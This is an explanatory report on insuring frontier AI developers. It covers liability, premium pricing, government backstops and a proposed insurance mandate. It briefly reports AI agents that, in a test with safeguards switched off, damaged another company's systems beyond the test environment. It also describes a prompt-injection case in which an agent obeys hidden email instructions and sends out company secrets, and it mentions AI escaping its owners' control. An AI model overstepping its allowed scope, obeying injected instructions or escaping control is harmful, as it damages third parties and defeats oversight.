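Whether a cyber insurance policy pays a claim could depend on how it defines "user." If a user must be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent did on its own. A review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check the definition in their policies.

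OpenAI had also switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and an insurer might argue that a company testing hacking skills without safeguards should have expected a break-in. OpenAI could answer that it meant the agents to attack only the test environment. A specialist AI policy might not help, because the model named in the policy is unlikely to be an unreleased one that is still being tested.

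Even if the policy's wording favoured OpenAI, a liability insurer would pay only what OpenAI legally owed. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the insurer might argue that OpenAI owed nothing. It could also refuse to fund the $100m of computing power, because a contribution to community defences does not compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

Hugging Face's own cyber insurance would probably pay fastest. Its insurer could then usually sue OpenAI in Hugging Face's place, and the two companies' insurers would again dispute OpenAI's policies.

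OpenAI's reported $300m of cover is large enough for the sums in this case. But insurers didn't write the policies with AI agents in mind, so it may be unclear whether they apply. Clearer wording could fix that without insurers offering more cover, though if that wording were a broad AI exclusion, OpenAI would bear the whole loss.

### Whether lack of insurance amounts to a prohibition

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, a lack of insurance has much the same effect as a legal ban. He is writing mainly about businesses that use AI. Fathom, a non-profit, funded the research and developed the idea of independent auditors for AI, which the paper recommends as a way to make AI easier to insure.

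Allen's main example is the tankers that carried Iranian crude until 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off their liability insurance and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. But nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the example shows what happens when cover is both compulsory and unavailable. The European Union also banned imports of Iranian oil that year, which would have reduced exports even if the tankers had stayed insured.

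Under current law, a lack of adequate insurance has not stopped frontier developers. OpenAI kept training models with cover worth a small fraction of the claims against it. Anthropic paid part of a settlement from its own funds, told investors that it might be uninsurable, and then raised more money in a public offering than any company before it.

This evidence concerns only one way a liability rule could stop development, which is by frightening owners and lenders into withdrawing. It shows that owners will accept uninsured liability when a victim usually has to prove negligence, but they might be less willing under strict liability. It does not support a law that required billions of dollars of insurance and accepted no substitute, which would stop frontier development today because nobody sells that much cover.

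Allen's claim is more plausible for businesses that use AI. Many customers won't hire a supplier without proof of insurance, much as mortgage contracts required some building owners to have terrorism cover in 2002. If an engineering firm's insurer excluded mistakes made with AI, the firm might have to stop using AI to keep its clients. It could go back to working without AI, whereas a frontier developer has little other business.

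Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, says that legal liability has already held back the use of AI at larger companies, but he sells insurance against that liability. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, gives better evidence of demand. Of the 600 corporate insurance buyers it surveyed in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. That doesn't show that liability has held back their use of AI, because a business can want insurance for something it would do anyway.

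RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) reports that businesses have kept adopting AI quickly while the insurance market remains fragmented. That would be hard to explain if a lack of insurance worked like a ban. Silent cover may be part of the reason, since it still gives many businesses some insurance for AI losses. Their behaviour could change if AI exclusions became common.

CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Insurers exclude 90 of the 112 combinations, but a business needs only one policy that covers each risk. A cyber policy, for example, can cover a data breach even if the other seven exclude it. Injuries, privacy breaches and discrimination by hiring software all remain insurable under at least one kind of policy, though some other AI risks are not covered by any of the eight.

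Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) likewise finds that many traditional policies should cover AI losses. But courts do not always side with policyholders. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

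Lack of insurance will probably prevent a minority of AI uses, especially by small firms whose clients insist on cover. This could reduce frontier developers' income, even if they never need a policy themselves, because businesses are among their main customers.

### Calls for a government backstop

Some insurance industry officials have asked the government to cover part of the largest AI losses. AIUC's July report, co-written with employees of Aon and two large insurers, outlines a scheme based on the one for American nuclear reactors. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500m, and an industry fund would pay the next few tens of billions. The report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100bn in direct damage. If the industry fund held $20bn, the government or the victims would bear almost $80bn.

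If five frontier developers contributed equally to a $20bn fund, each would owe $4bn, compared with about $158m for each American reactor. Alphabet could pay that, but a start-up might not be able to, and its unpaid share would fall on the others or leave the fund short.

CSIS supports a backstop of this kind but wants Congress to collect data on AI incidents first, so that lawmakers know what they are promising. The federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982, and Congress has promised only to consider relief for losses above the cap, although Allen describes the federal government as backing the reactor owners' payments. A guaranteed federal payment for AI would therefore be more generous than the nuclear scheme it copies.

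Allen also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists were right and no catastrophe occurred. But a free guarantee has value even if it is never used, as does the cap on reactor owners' liability. If the chance of an $80bn payment were 0.1% a year, the guarantee would be worth $80m a year to the developers and insurers it protected. AIUC makes a similar criticism of the terrorism scheme, which it says works as a subsidy. Congress could reduce the subsidy to AI developers by charging them for the guarantee according to their risk.

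Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He hopes that insurers' scrutiny would force developers to invest more in safety. A mandate that required more coverage than insurers now sell would need a backstop or another substitute for the missing coverage. Aon's Kalinich, testifying to the Senate in July 2025, asked for a national framework for AI regulation and warned that AI losses occurring together could be impossible to quantify, according to Browne Jacobson's *Aon Calls For National AI Regulation Framework* (2025).

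China has gone further in supporting insurance for businesses. In March 2026 four of its government bodies told insurers to develop products for AI and other priority technologies, backed by a national system of risk reserves. China's largest property insurer, which the state controls, has tried out policies that cover intellectual property and reputation claims over AI-generated content. These are ordinary commercial risks, so the policies are little evidence of whether the state would pay for a catastrophe.

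An American backstop would also need to define clearly which losses it covers. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different places at once, whereas a reactor accident happens at a known site under one regulator. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4bn of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

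## How insurers put a price on catastrophic AI risk

An insurer covering AI catastrophes would have no past ones from which to calculate a premium. Insurers have methods for dealing with this problem, which they have already faced with nuclear reactors and terrorist attacks. But for very large and rare losses, the premium can depend far more on the size of the policy than on how dangerous the customer is, so a careful developer could pay almost as much as a careless one.

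### From scenarios to a premium

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and at what price, starts by listing accidents that could lead to a claim, then estimates the frequency (how often it will happen) and severity (how much it will cost) of each one. The table gives invented figures for one frontier developer, on the assumption that the developer would be liable every time and would have at most one such accident a year.

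| Accident | Yearly chance | Loss | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents damage computers at thousands of companies | 0.75% | $1bn | 1% |
| Criminals use the model to shut down a power grid | 0.2% | $20bn | 0.25% |
| Someone uses the model to start an epidemic | 0.05% | $1tn | 0.05% |

Insurers plot the last column against the size of the loss to get a loss exceedance curve. They use it to find the probable maximum loss, the largest loss they can reasonably expect over a given period. According to Trout, one common benchmark is the loss they expect once in 250 years, or a 0.4% chance each year. In the table that loss is $1bn, because anything larger happens only once in 400 years. An insurer that planned for this benchmark would ignore both the power cut and the epidemic.

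Suppose the developer wants $500m of cover. Any of the three accidents would use up the whole limit, so the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $500m, and its expected payout is $5m a year. It must also have the $500m available if a claim arrives. If it sets that sum aside for this policy alone, its investors will want a return for risking it. A return of 8% a year, on top of the interest the money earns in safe bonds, costs the insurer $40m. The annual premium is then $45m, or 9% of the limit, before the insurer's expenses.

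| Yearly chance of a total loss | Expected payout | Cost of capital | Premium | Premium rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5m | $40m | $42.5m | 8.5% |
| 1% | $5m | $40m | $45m | 9% |
| 2% | $10m | $40m | $50m | 10% |

Halving the danger lowers the premium by less than 6%, and doubling it raises the premium by 11%. A developer that spent $3m a year on a precaution that halved all three risks would lose money, because its premium would fall by only $2.5m. But the same precaution would reduce the public's expected losses by about $274m a year.

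The premium is even less sensitive to the risk of the worst accident. If the chance of the epidemic doubled to 0.1%, the expected harm would rise by $500m a year but the premium by only $250,000, because the policy pays $500m whether the accident costs $1bn or $1tn. So if most of the harm is far above the policy's limit, a premium can't show whether a developer does more harm than good, which is what Weil hopes it will do.

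The surcharge for uncertainty can also be small compared with the cost of capital. Suppose half of an insurer's experts put the yearly chance of a total loss at 0.2% and the other half at 1.8%. The average is still 1%, but a cautious insurer might charge for the higher figure, which would add $4m to the premium. Weil expects this surcharge to reward openness, but in this example openness would save the developer at most $4m out of $49m.

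A rate of 9% is high. Trout puts typical rates at 0.05–0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3–3% for policies that cover technology companies' mistakes, although insurers have mentioned 6–10% to him for catastrophic AI risks. The project described at the start could do $500bn of damage. By the same method, the capital behind a $500bn policy would cost $40bn a year, but the project had $1.9bn a year to spend on insurance. A law that required cover for the worst case would therefore stop that project even if an insurer knew the risk exactly and were willing to sell the policy.

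### Policyholders who depend on one model

Insurers usually charge less than this because the same capital can back many policies. Suppose an insurer sells ten of the $500m policies to companies whose accidents are unrelated. If it holds $1bn, it can pay two total losses in a year, and three or more in the same year would happen about once in 9,000 years. The capital now costs each customer $8m, and the premium falls to $13m, or 2.6% of the limit. A customer that halves its risk also saves a larger share of its premium than before, 19%.

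But if all ten companies rely on the same AI model, one fault could make them all claim at once. The insurer would then need $5bn to be sure of paying, and each premium would return to $45m.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's July report, that more than 80% of AI deployments rely on models from just three companies. Many businesses that build on these models keep a second supplier ready, which reduces the danger of an outage. This helps less against attacks that work on every major model, which researchers have already demonstrated.

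Courts and legislatures can also cause many policyholders to claim at once. Trout and colleagues warn that a single appeal ruling or new law could increase the liability of every AI company. They partly blame unexpected changes in legal doctrine for the crisis in American liability insurance in the 1980s. Insurers would therefore have reason to raise prices if they expected a state to adopt strict liability, even before it did.

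Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, used insurers' public statements about their policies to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They identified three problems that ordinary insurance handles badly. The first is that some AI systems are so easy to attack that they need better safeguards before anyone insures them. The second is deliberate misconduct, which insurers have never wanted to pay for. The third is dependence on a few models, the only one of the three they considered new.

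The American nuclear pool shows how cheap cover can be when insurers spread a risk widely. Its rate is about 0.22%, a fortieth of the rate in the example. This is partly because each insurer backs its share with capital that also backs its storm and motor policies, which it can do because a reactor accident is unlikely to coincide with a hurricane.

A pool for frontier AI could spread risk as nuclear insurance pools do, but less effectively. An insurer that took a share of a developer's policy would probably also insure hundreds of businesses that use the developer's model, under policies that do not mention AI. One fault in the model could produce claims on all of these policies. American insurers do not have this problem with reactors, because their ordinary policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers that want to cover frontier developers therefore have a reason to exclude AI from their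 other policies.

Insurers could instead pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the whole sum in advance, earn a high rate of interest and lose their money if the disaster happens. This protection is expensive because the capital backs only one risk, as in the $45m example. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### What replaces loss records

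Insurers build causal models of rare disasters by breaking an accident into steps and estimating the chance of each. For the power cut in the first table, an insurer might estimate a 50% yearly chance that a capable criminal group tries to use the AI model, a 10% chance that it gets past the safeguards and a 4% chance that the attack then works. Multiplying the three gives a yearly chance of 0.2%.

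Small mistakes in the estimates multiply too. If each of the three estimates should have been twice as high, the true chance is 1.6%, eight times the insurer's figure, and the premium for the $500m policy should have been $52m instead of $45m. European insurers objected to compulsory AI cover partly because they had too little data. But when capital makes up most of the price, an insurer can badly misjudge one of its main scenarios and still charge roughly the right amount. Data matters more when many policies share the capital, because the expected payout is then a larger part of the price.

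Trout and colleagues recommend testing the AI system itself as a substitute for claims records. In red teaming, experts try to make a system misbehave, which shows how bad a failure could be. In a performance evaluation, testers run the system on realistic tasks and count how often it fails. They may also use chaos testing, deliberately corrupting one agent's work to see whether the error spreads to other agents.

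The insurer puts these results into a formula that multiplies the cost of a failure by its chance per task and the number of tasks, then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent handles 5m payments a year and makes a serious mistake in one out of every million, at a cost of $200,000 each. The expected loss is $1m. If the insurer adds 50% because the customer is a bank, then adds 25% for the risk of many claims at once, then takes off 20% for good safeguards, the figure becomes $1.5m. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $1.67m.

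The method suits routine mistakes, which testers can reproduce, but it works badly for catastrophes. If a system completes 10,000 simulated tasks without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a model that does 10m tasks a day would cause 3,000 disasters a day. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more useful because they can show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, though not how many people will try.

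Audits avoid some of these difficulties, because an auditor can check a precaution without estimating any probabilities. One rule for AI agents, which Trout and colleagues call the "rule of two", allows an agent to do at most two of three things:

- read material from untrusted sources
- see private data
- send information outside the company or make important changes inside it

An AI agent that can read outside emails, access a company's secrets and send messages might follow instructions hidden in a malicious email and send the secrets to the attacker. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that uses such agents, or charge it more. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

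Such discounts are only as reliable as the audits they are based on. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain sell checks on AI systems. Trout and colleagues found that few, if any, are accredited by the national accreditation body, and they expect the quality of the firms' work to vary widely.

Audits and tests also go out of date quickly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, so it could grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Weil's rule would help by requiring an insurer to reassess a developer that starts a new frontier training run. Trout and colleagues would go further by having insurers test customers regularly and track how much they use AI, as some motor insurers record how people drive.

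### Published scenarios and their figures

The insurance industry has begun to publish AI loss scenarios, but many of them rest on opinion. Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no credible underwriting or claims data, as it explains in *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026). The members considered four kinds of policy. According to the association's announcement, *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), they expected the greatest impact in professional indemnity insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. The association reports in its summary that they rated the impact of a product recall as "minimal" and that of an accident and health scenario as "low".

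A longer list from Lloyd's Market Association (2026) includes an AI error that contaminates drinking water and a terrorist attack with an AI-controlled drone. Such a list helps an insurer find the policies it might have to pay out on, which is the first step in underwriting. The insurer still needs the frequency and cost of such events before it can draw a loss exceedance curve.

The members also thought their customers were largely managing AI risks adequately. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Insurers may have picked the better-run businesses as customers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

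Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than roughly $50bn and almost none for larger ones. They also think a disaster with $100bn of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if businesses stopped using AI and insurers withdrew. They based this figure on an analogy with cyberattack scenarios, not on an AI catastrophe model. In July 2026 they were still calling on modelling firms and regulators to develop formal AI scenarios, with estimates of losses expected once in 100 or 250 years.

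The mathematics for such models already exists. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, recommends copulas, which are formulas that describe how likely several customers are to have a very bad year together. Insurers need to know how strong that link is, but there have been too few AI catastrophes to measure it. The paper suggests estimating it from cloud outages, faulty software updates and similar events.

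The best-known recent event of this kind is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. It cost insurers $400m to $1.5bn, according to estimates that Trout collected. But businesses noticed this failure at once because their computers stopped working. An AI agent can keep running and produce plausible wrong answers for weeks, so a model based on outages could underestimate the damage. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports that the reinsurance broker also warns that existing approaches struggle with failures that spread through widely used models.

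Cyber insurance has had catastrophe models for longer, and their results depend heavily on which losses they include. Trout lists a 2019 estimate that a cyber catastrophe would cost US insurers $23.8bn, and a 2023 estimate that put the loss expected once in 250 years at $30bn. A third estimate, published by Lloyd's in 2023, put the cost to the US economy at $1.1tn. This figure is much larger partly because it includes uninsured losses and five years of lost economic growth.

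After two decades of cyber insurance, the two insurance estimates are fairly close, but that may only mean that the modellers made similar assumptions. Nobody has been able to check the estimates against a real event of that size. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3bn, a tenth of the 2023 estimate.

### What cyber insurers could not measure

Cyber insurers have had more than 20 years to learn how to price a fast-changing digital risk. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that these insurers largely failed to measure or improve their customers' security, and that AI will be harder.

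Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, trace the failure first to missing data. American companies had to report stolen personal data but could usually keep other attacks secret, and most did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early cyber policies therefore covered little except data breaches. When insurers later widened their coverage, attackers changed their methods. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, produced a wave of claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not expected. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

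Insurers also had trouble telling a secure company from an insecure one. Most relied on questionnaires, which might cover whether a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. They based the premium mainly on the company's revenue and industry. A company could expect little or no discount for spending more on security, so the premium gave it little reason to do so.

Cyber insurers did not learn which precautions worked, even from their own claims. After an attack, an insurer typically supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability without making attacks much less likely. They fear that AI insurers would do the same by demanding symbolic safeguards that look good in a lawsuit.

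This evidence is a problem for Weil's plan to replace auditors with insurers. Many cyber insurers still use questionnaires, even though cyber insurers lost money on ransomware. An insurer that insists on a thorough inspection can lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't. Weil relies on competition to make prices accurate, but it has also kept inspections superficial.

Some of these problems would be smaller for insurers of frontier AI developers. Cyber insurers have too many customers to send engineers to each one. An insurer of frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen customers, each paying tens of millions of dollars, and those premiums would fund a permanent technical staff like the one the American nuclear pool has. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers may do well with self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

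Trout and colleagues defend cyber insurers partly by comparing their results before and during the 2020 surge in ransomware. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the gap in loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quarter of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They think the best insurers chose safer customers and made them improve their security. But they sorted the insurers by loss ratio, so luck would produce some of the gap even if every insurer were equally skilled.

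The other evidence is a German survey in which cyber losses rose about 70% over four years among insured businesses and 250% in the whole economy. Careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance, which would produce the same pattern. Insurance can also encourage crime, since a gang may demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay. Cyber insurers may have done somewhat better than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest, but neither comparison proves it.

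### Whether crude prices are good enough

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, but he argues that crude pricing still does some good. An insurer can easily see how large a company's operations are and which industries it sells to. If the premium rises with these, insurance limits how much the company does, even when it doesn't make the company more careful. He thinks this is valuable because competition probably makes developers release models too quickly and too widely.

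Insurers can also require a precaution without knowing its exact value. Many cyber insurers now refuse customers that lack multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Trout adds that a government agency would struggle to measure these risks too. Schwarcz and Wolff partly agree, but they want the government to make companies report incidents so that regulators and insurers can learn from them.

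Trout's argument about activity works well when the premium mostly reflects expected claims. It is weaker for the $500m policy, where most of the premium pays for capital. If the developer doubled its activity and thereby raised the chance of disaster from 1% to 2%, its premium would rise by only $5m. The $45m that pays for capital is close to a fixed fee, which would hardly slow Alphabet. A law could make insurance restrain large developers more by requiring more cover as their activity grows.

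A crude price also has to be right on average, and Trout has better evidence that insurers manage this. He reports that cyber insurers aim for a loss ratio between 40% and 60%, and that theirs was 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya. Between 2015 and 2017, only about one in 20 insurers that write the largest and most complicated policies paid out more than they collected. Premiums have risen little since the CrowdStrike failure. Insurers seem to have charged enough for the disasters that have happened so far.

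This is weak evidence about larger disasters. A loss that insurers expect once in 250 years has only about an 8% chance of happening over 20 years, so insurers could have charged far too little to cover it and still made money every year. Trout acknowledges that they also kept their exposure small through exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Cyber insurers pass half their premiums to reinsurers, which suggests they don't want to bear the risk alone.

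Loss ratios for cyber insurance rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to Covid-19, because criminals took advantage of employees who suddenly worked from home on poorly protected computers. He therefore counts it as a failure to foresee a pandemic, not a failure to price cyber risk. This plausibly explains part of the increase, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic.

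### Risks that insurers recognised and risks they missed

Trout compares cyber insurance with cover for nuclear accidents, pandemics and terrorism. He concludes that insurers price a risk adequately if they know it exists, even when they are unsure how likely it is. He calls these risks "known unknowns". Insurers' worst losses came from risks they had not considered.

| Risk | Had insurers considered it? | What happened |
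|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | Yes | The pool has been profitable, and its members keep more of the risk than they used to |
| Cyber catastrophe | Yes | Profitable in most years, with low limits and many exclusions |
| Pandemic, life insurance | Yes | Insurers had modelled epidemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19 |
| Pandemic, business interruption insurance | Not long lockdowns | Heavy losses, and some courts rejected insurers' exclusions |
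| Terrorism before September 2001 | Not on that scale | Record losses, followed by exclusions and much higher prices |

After the September 2001 attacks, the premium Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Modelling firms have since begun to sell terrorism models. Underwriters told Trout that they have little confidence in these models but find them better than nothing. He infers that just putting a danger on the list of scenarios helps a great deal.

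The comparison is useful, but it sorts the risks with hindsight. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, yet American insurers hardly reacted. They had considered terrorism and badly underestimated it. Many business interruption insurers had also considered pandemics, and believed their policies excluded pandemic losses. Their mistake was in the policy wording, so a better estimate of the probability would not have fixed it. An insurer can therefore recognise a risk and still charge too little for it.

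Not all of the successes apply to AI either. Life insurers can study centuries of epidemics, but nobody has comparable records for AI. Nuclear and cyber insurers lacked good records, as AI insurers do, but they limited their potential losses. Their history suggests that insurers can sustain a market for the first few hundred million dollars of an AI developer's liability, but it provides little evidence about whether they could price a policy covering most of the damage from a catastrophe.

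AI developers publish warnings about AI-assisted bioterrorism and systems that escape their owners' control, so insurers should already know about both risks. By Trout's reasoning, this makes such disasters less likely to ruin insurers by surprise. But insurers can also refuse to cover a danger they recognise. In the late 1990s, they expected computers to fail when the year changed to 2000, so they excluded the resulting losses and pressed customers to repair their systems. Trout notes that insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and using the claims to work out prices. They can't price catastrophes this way, and he finds that they typically leave the market instead.

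## Cristian Trout's proposal for a mandate on frontier developers

A law that requires catastrophe cover therefore works only if someone will sell it. Cristian Trout, who has worked on this problem, proposed a liability rule for AI catastrophes in 2024, as an independent researcher, and designed an insurance mandate in a December 2025 article. By then he worked for the AI insurer AIUC. Trout discloses this and says the company did not pay for the research, which two non-profit groups supported. AIUC's policies are far smaller than the ones he wants to require, but compulsory insurance would probably still bring more business to companies like it.

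### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

The 2024 plan applies to what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the way the system failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable, so it could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful. It could still argue that a victim had wrongly caused the harm or had failed to limit their own losses.

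Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not the cloud provider or the business that used the model. Trout took this idea from nuclear law, where it allowed insurers to offer more cover. He singles out developers because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as systems become more autonomous and their users understand less about them. Trout and colleagues note that under the usual form of exclusive liability, the developer could still try to recover what it paid from a business that had contributed to the disaster.

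Developers would have to insure this liability, partly because many could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Trout also thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, since a company that judged it correctly would have moved more slowly. A premium makes overconfident developers pay now for a loss they do not expect. If insurance were voluntary, the most dangerous companies would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else.

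### Whether a $200bn cap would reduce care

Trout wants a cap on liability because he expects premiums to be prohibitive without one. He also argues that raising the cap much above about $200bn would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. He gives no data for this figure.

His claim depends on which precautions are available. Suppose a developer's project has a 0.05% yearly chance of causing $500bn of harm, and a precaution costing $60m a year would halve that chance. With a $200bn cap, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $50m, less than it costs. Without a cap, it would reduce the expected damages of a developer rich enough to pay for the whole disaster by $125m, so the developer would buy it. The cap therefore makes this developer less careful. Trout is right only if developers have no precautions like this one left to take.

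A developer with $50bn could pay neither $200bn nor $500bn, so raising the cap from the first sum to the second would make no difference to it. This is why Trout wants the cap well above what developers can pay. But the richest developers have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $200bn cap could protect their shareholders from damages the companies were able to pay.

The other half of his claim, that a higher cap would reduce activity, fits poorly with his later work. In 2024 he treated that reduction as a drawback, but by 2025 he thought competition was probably making developers release too much too soon. If so, a rule that slowed them down could be an improvement.

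### From money to supervision

In his 2024 paper, Trout treated developers' inability to pay as a main reason for compulsory insurance. In the 2025 paper he concluded, to his surprise, that other problems matter at least as much. A $20bn policy would add little to what Alphabet could pay. He also doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI very differently if the companies had to keep $20bn in cash in case of an accident.

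Trout thinks developers take too little care mainly because they are racing for market share and because many of their founders are overconfident. Each developer also underinvests in safety research, since its rivals can copy the results. An accident at one developer would damage the reputation of them all, but the one responsible would bear only part of that damage. Setting aside a large sum for victims does not solve any of these problems, but an outside institution that inspects developers, pays for shared research and refuses to insure reckless projects might.

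### A shallow mandate and a deep one

Trout compares two possible laws to show how much the design matters.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
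| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, or for systemic failures of AI agents |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including a company's own captive | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captive that covers a single company |

He expects the shallow mandate to be easy to meet. Several specialist insurers would compete for the business, and some would charge too little to win customers and collect claims data. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers. The mandate would force hardly any developers to stop work, but it would also do little to improve safety.

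The deep mandate would force insurers to study the worst accidents closely. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100m, and a $2bn policy for one developer would justify a permanent staff of engineers. But this mandate could stop frontier development, because it requires coverage that insurers do not currently sell.

### What insurers told him

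Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500m. The insurers are unnamed and spoke privately, and they had a reason to quote high prices to someone planning to make their product compulsory. But OpenAI's reported $300m of cover falls in the same range.

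At a rate of 6–10%, a $2bn policy would cost $120m to $200m a year. This is an extrapolation, since nobody quoted a price for that amount, and the real rate could be much higher. The largest developers could still afford it. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) had passed $65bn by the end of July. A $200m premium would be about 0.3% of that, and a $1bn premium, which assumes a rate of 50%, would be about 1.5%.

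Small developers could not afford the required cover. According to figures that Trout collected in mid-2025, Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100m and Mistral about $30m. Both might have grown a great deal since, but at that size even the lower premium would have exceeded either company's revenue. Trout's mandate would probably not apply to them, because it covers only developers at the very frontier. He suggests that a legislature that wanted to include smaller companies could make the required cover rise with a developer's activity. A $50m policy at the same rates would cost $3m to $5m. Cohere could have afforded that, but it would have taken at least a tenth of Mistral's revenue.

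The largest developers would need $2bn of cover, and insurers seem willing to sell perhaps a quarter of that. If a legislature passed the deep mandate and changed nothing else, every developer it covered would have to stop, including those that could pay the premium many times over. Trout does not want this result, and calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory".

The insurance industry probably has enough money to write such policies. Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. But insurers do not want to commit so much of their capital to AI.

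### Whether developers may insure themselves

The easiest way for a rich developer to comply would be to set up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Alphabet could put $2bn into one, buy a policy from it and carry on as before. Trout wants to forbid this because a captive would have no reason to question its parent's optimism or slow its release schedule. It would also have no other customers to judge its rating. He adds that captives would divide the industry, since the largest developers would insure themselves and leave smaller rivals with no market to buy from.

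These are good reasons if the aim is supervision. But companies complied with the American tanker rule and the Texas bonding rule largely because both allowed substitutes for ordinary insurance. A ban on captive insurers would remove the only substitute that the biggest developers could use immediately. It would protect competition only if smaller companies could buy coverage elsewhere, and at present none of them could.

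A legislature could keep much of the supervision without this risk by making each developer buy the first $300m of cover from an independent insurer and allowing a captive to provide the other $1.7bn. At the rates insurers mentioned, the first part would cost between $18m and $30m a year. A policy of that size would get serious attention from an insurer, provided the law stopped the insurer from excluding catastrophes. However, the insurer would lose at most $300m, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $200bn accident than a $2bn one, and a start-up might be unable to fund the other $1.7bn itself.

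Trout's article rules out "pure" captive insurers, which cover only their parent company. The industry mutual he prefers is, as Trout and colleagues describe it, a group captive, which several companies own together. A law that barred all captives could therefore prohibit the mutual that was supposed to make compliance possible.

### Forming a mutual

Trout wants the government to encourage frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with something more expensive if they don't. A mutual has no outside shareholders and returns any surplus to its members, so he expects its premiums to be substantially lower. It could also borrow engineers from its members, as nuclear organisations do, to gain expertise that ordinary insurers lack.

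Trout only outlines how the mutual would raise its money. He and his colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to provide most of it, so most would have to come from the members. Suppose five developers each need $2bn of cover. They would need to set aside $10bn in total if each insured itself. If each put $400m into a mutual instead, it would hold $2bn, enough to pay one full claim. The developers would then pay yearly premiums and get back whatever the mutual did not need.

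The saving depends on the developers not having disasters at the same time. If criminals found an attack that worked on two members' models, the mutual would owe $4bn but have only $2bn. Five members are also very few for an insurer. One full claim would empty the mutual, and its members would have to refill it or lose the cover they need to operate.

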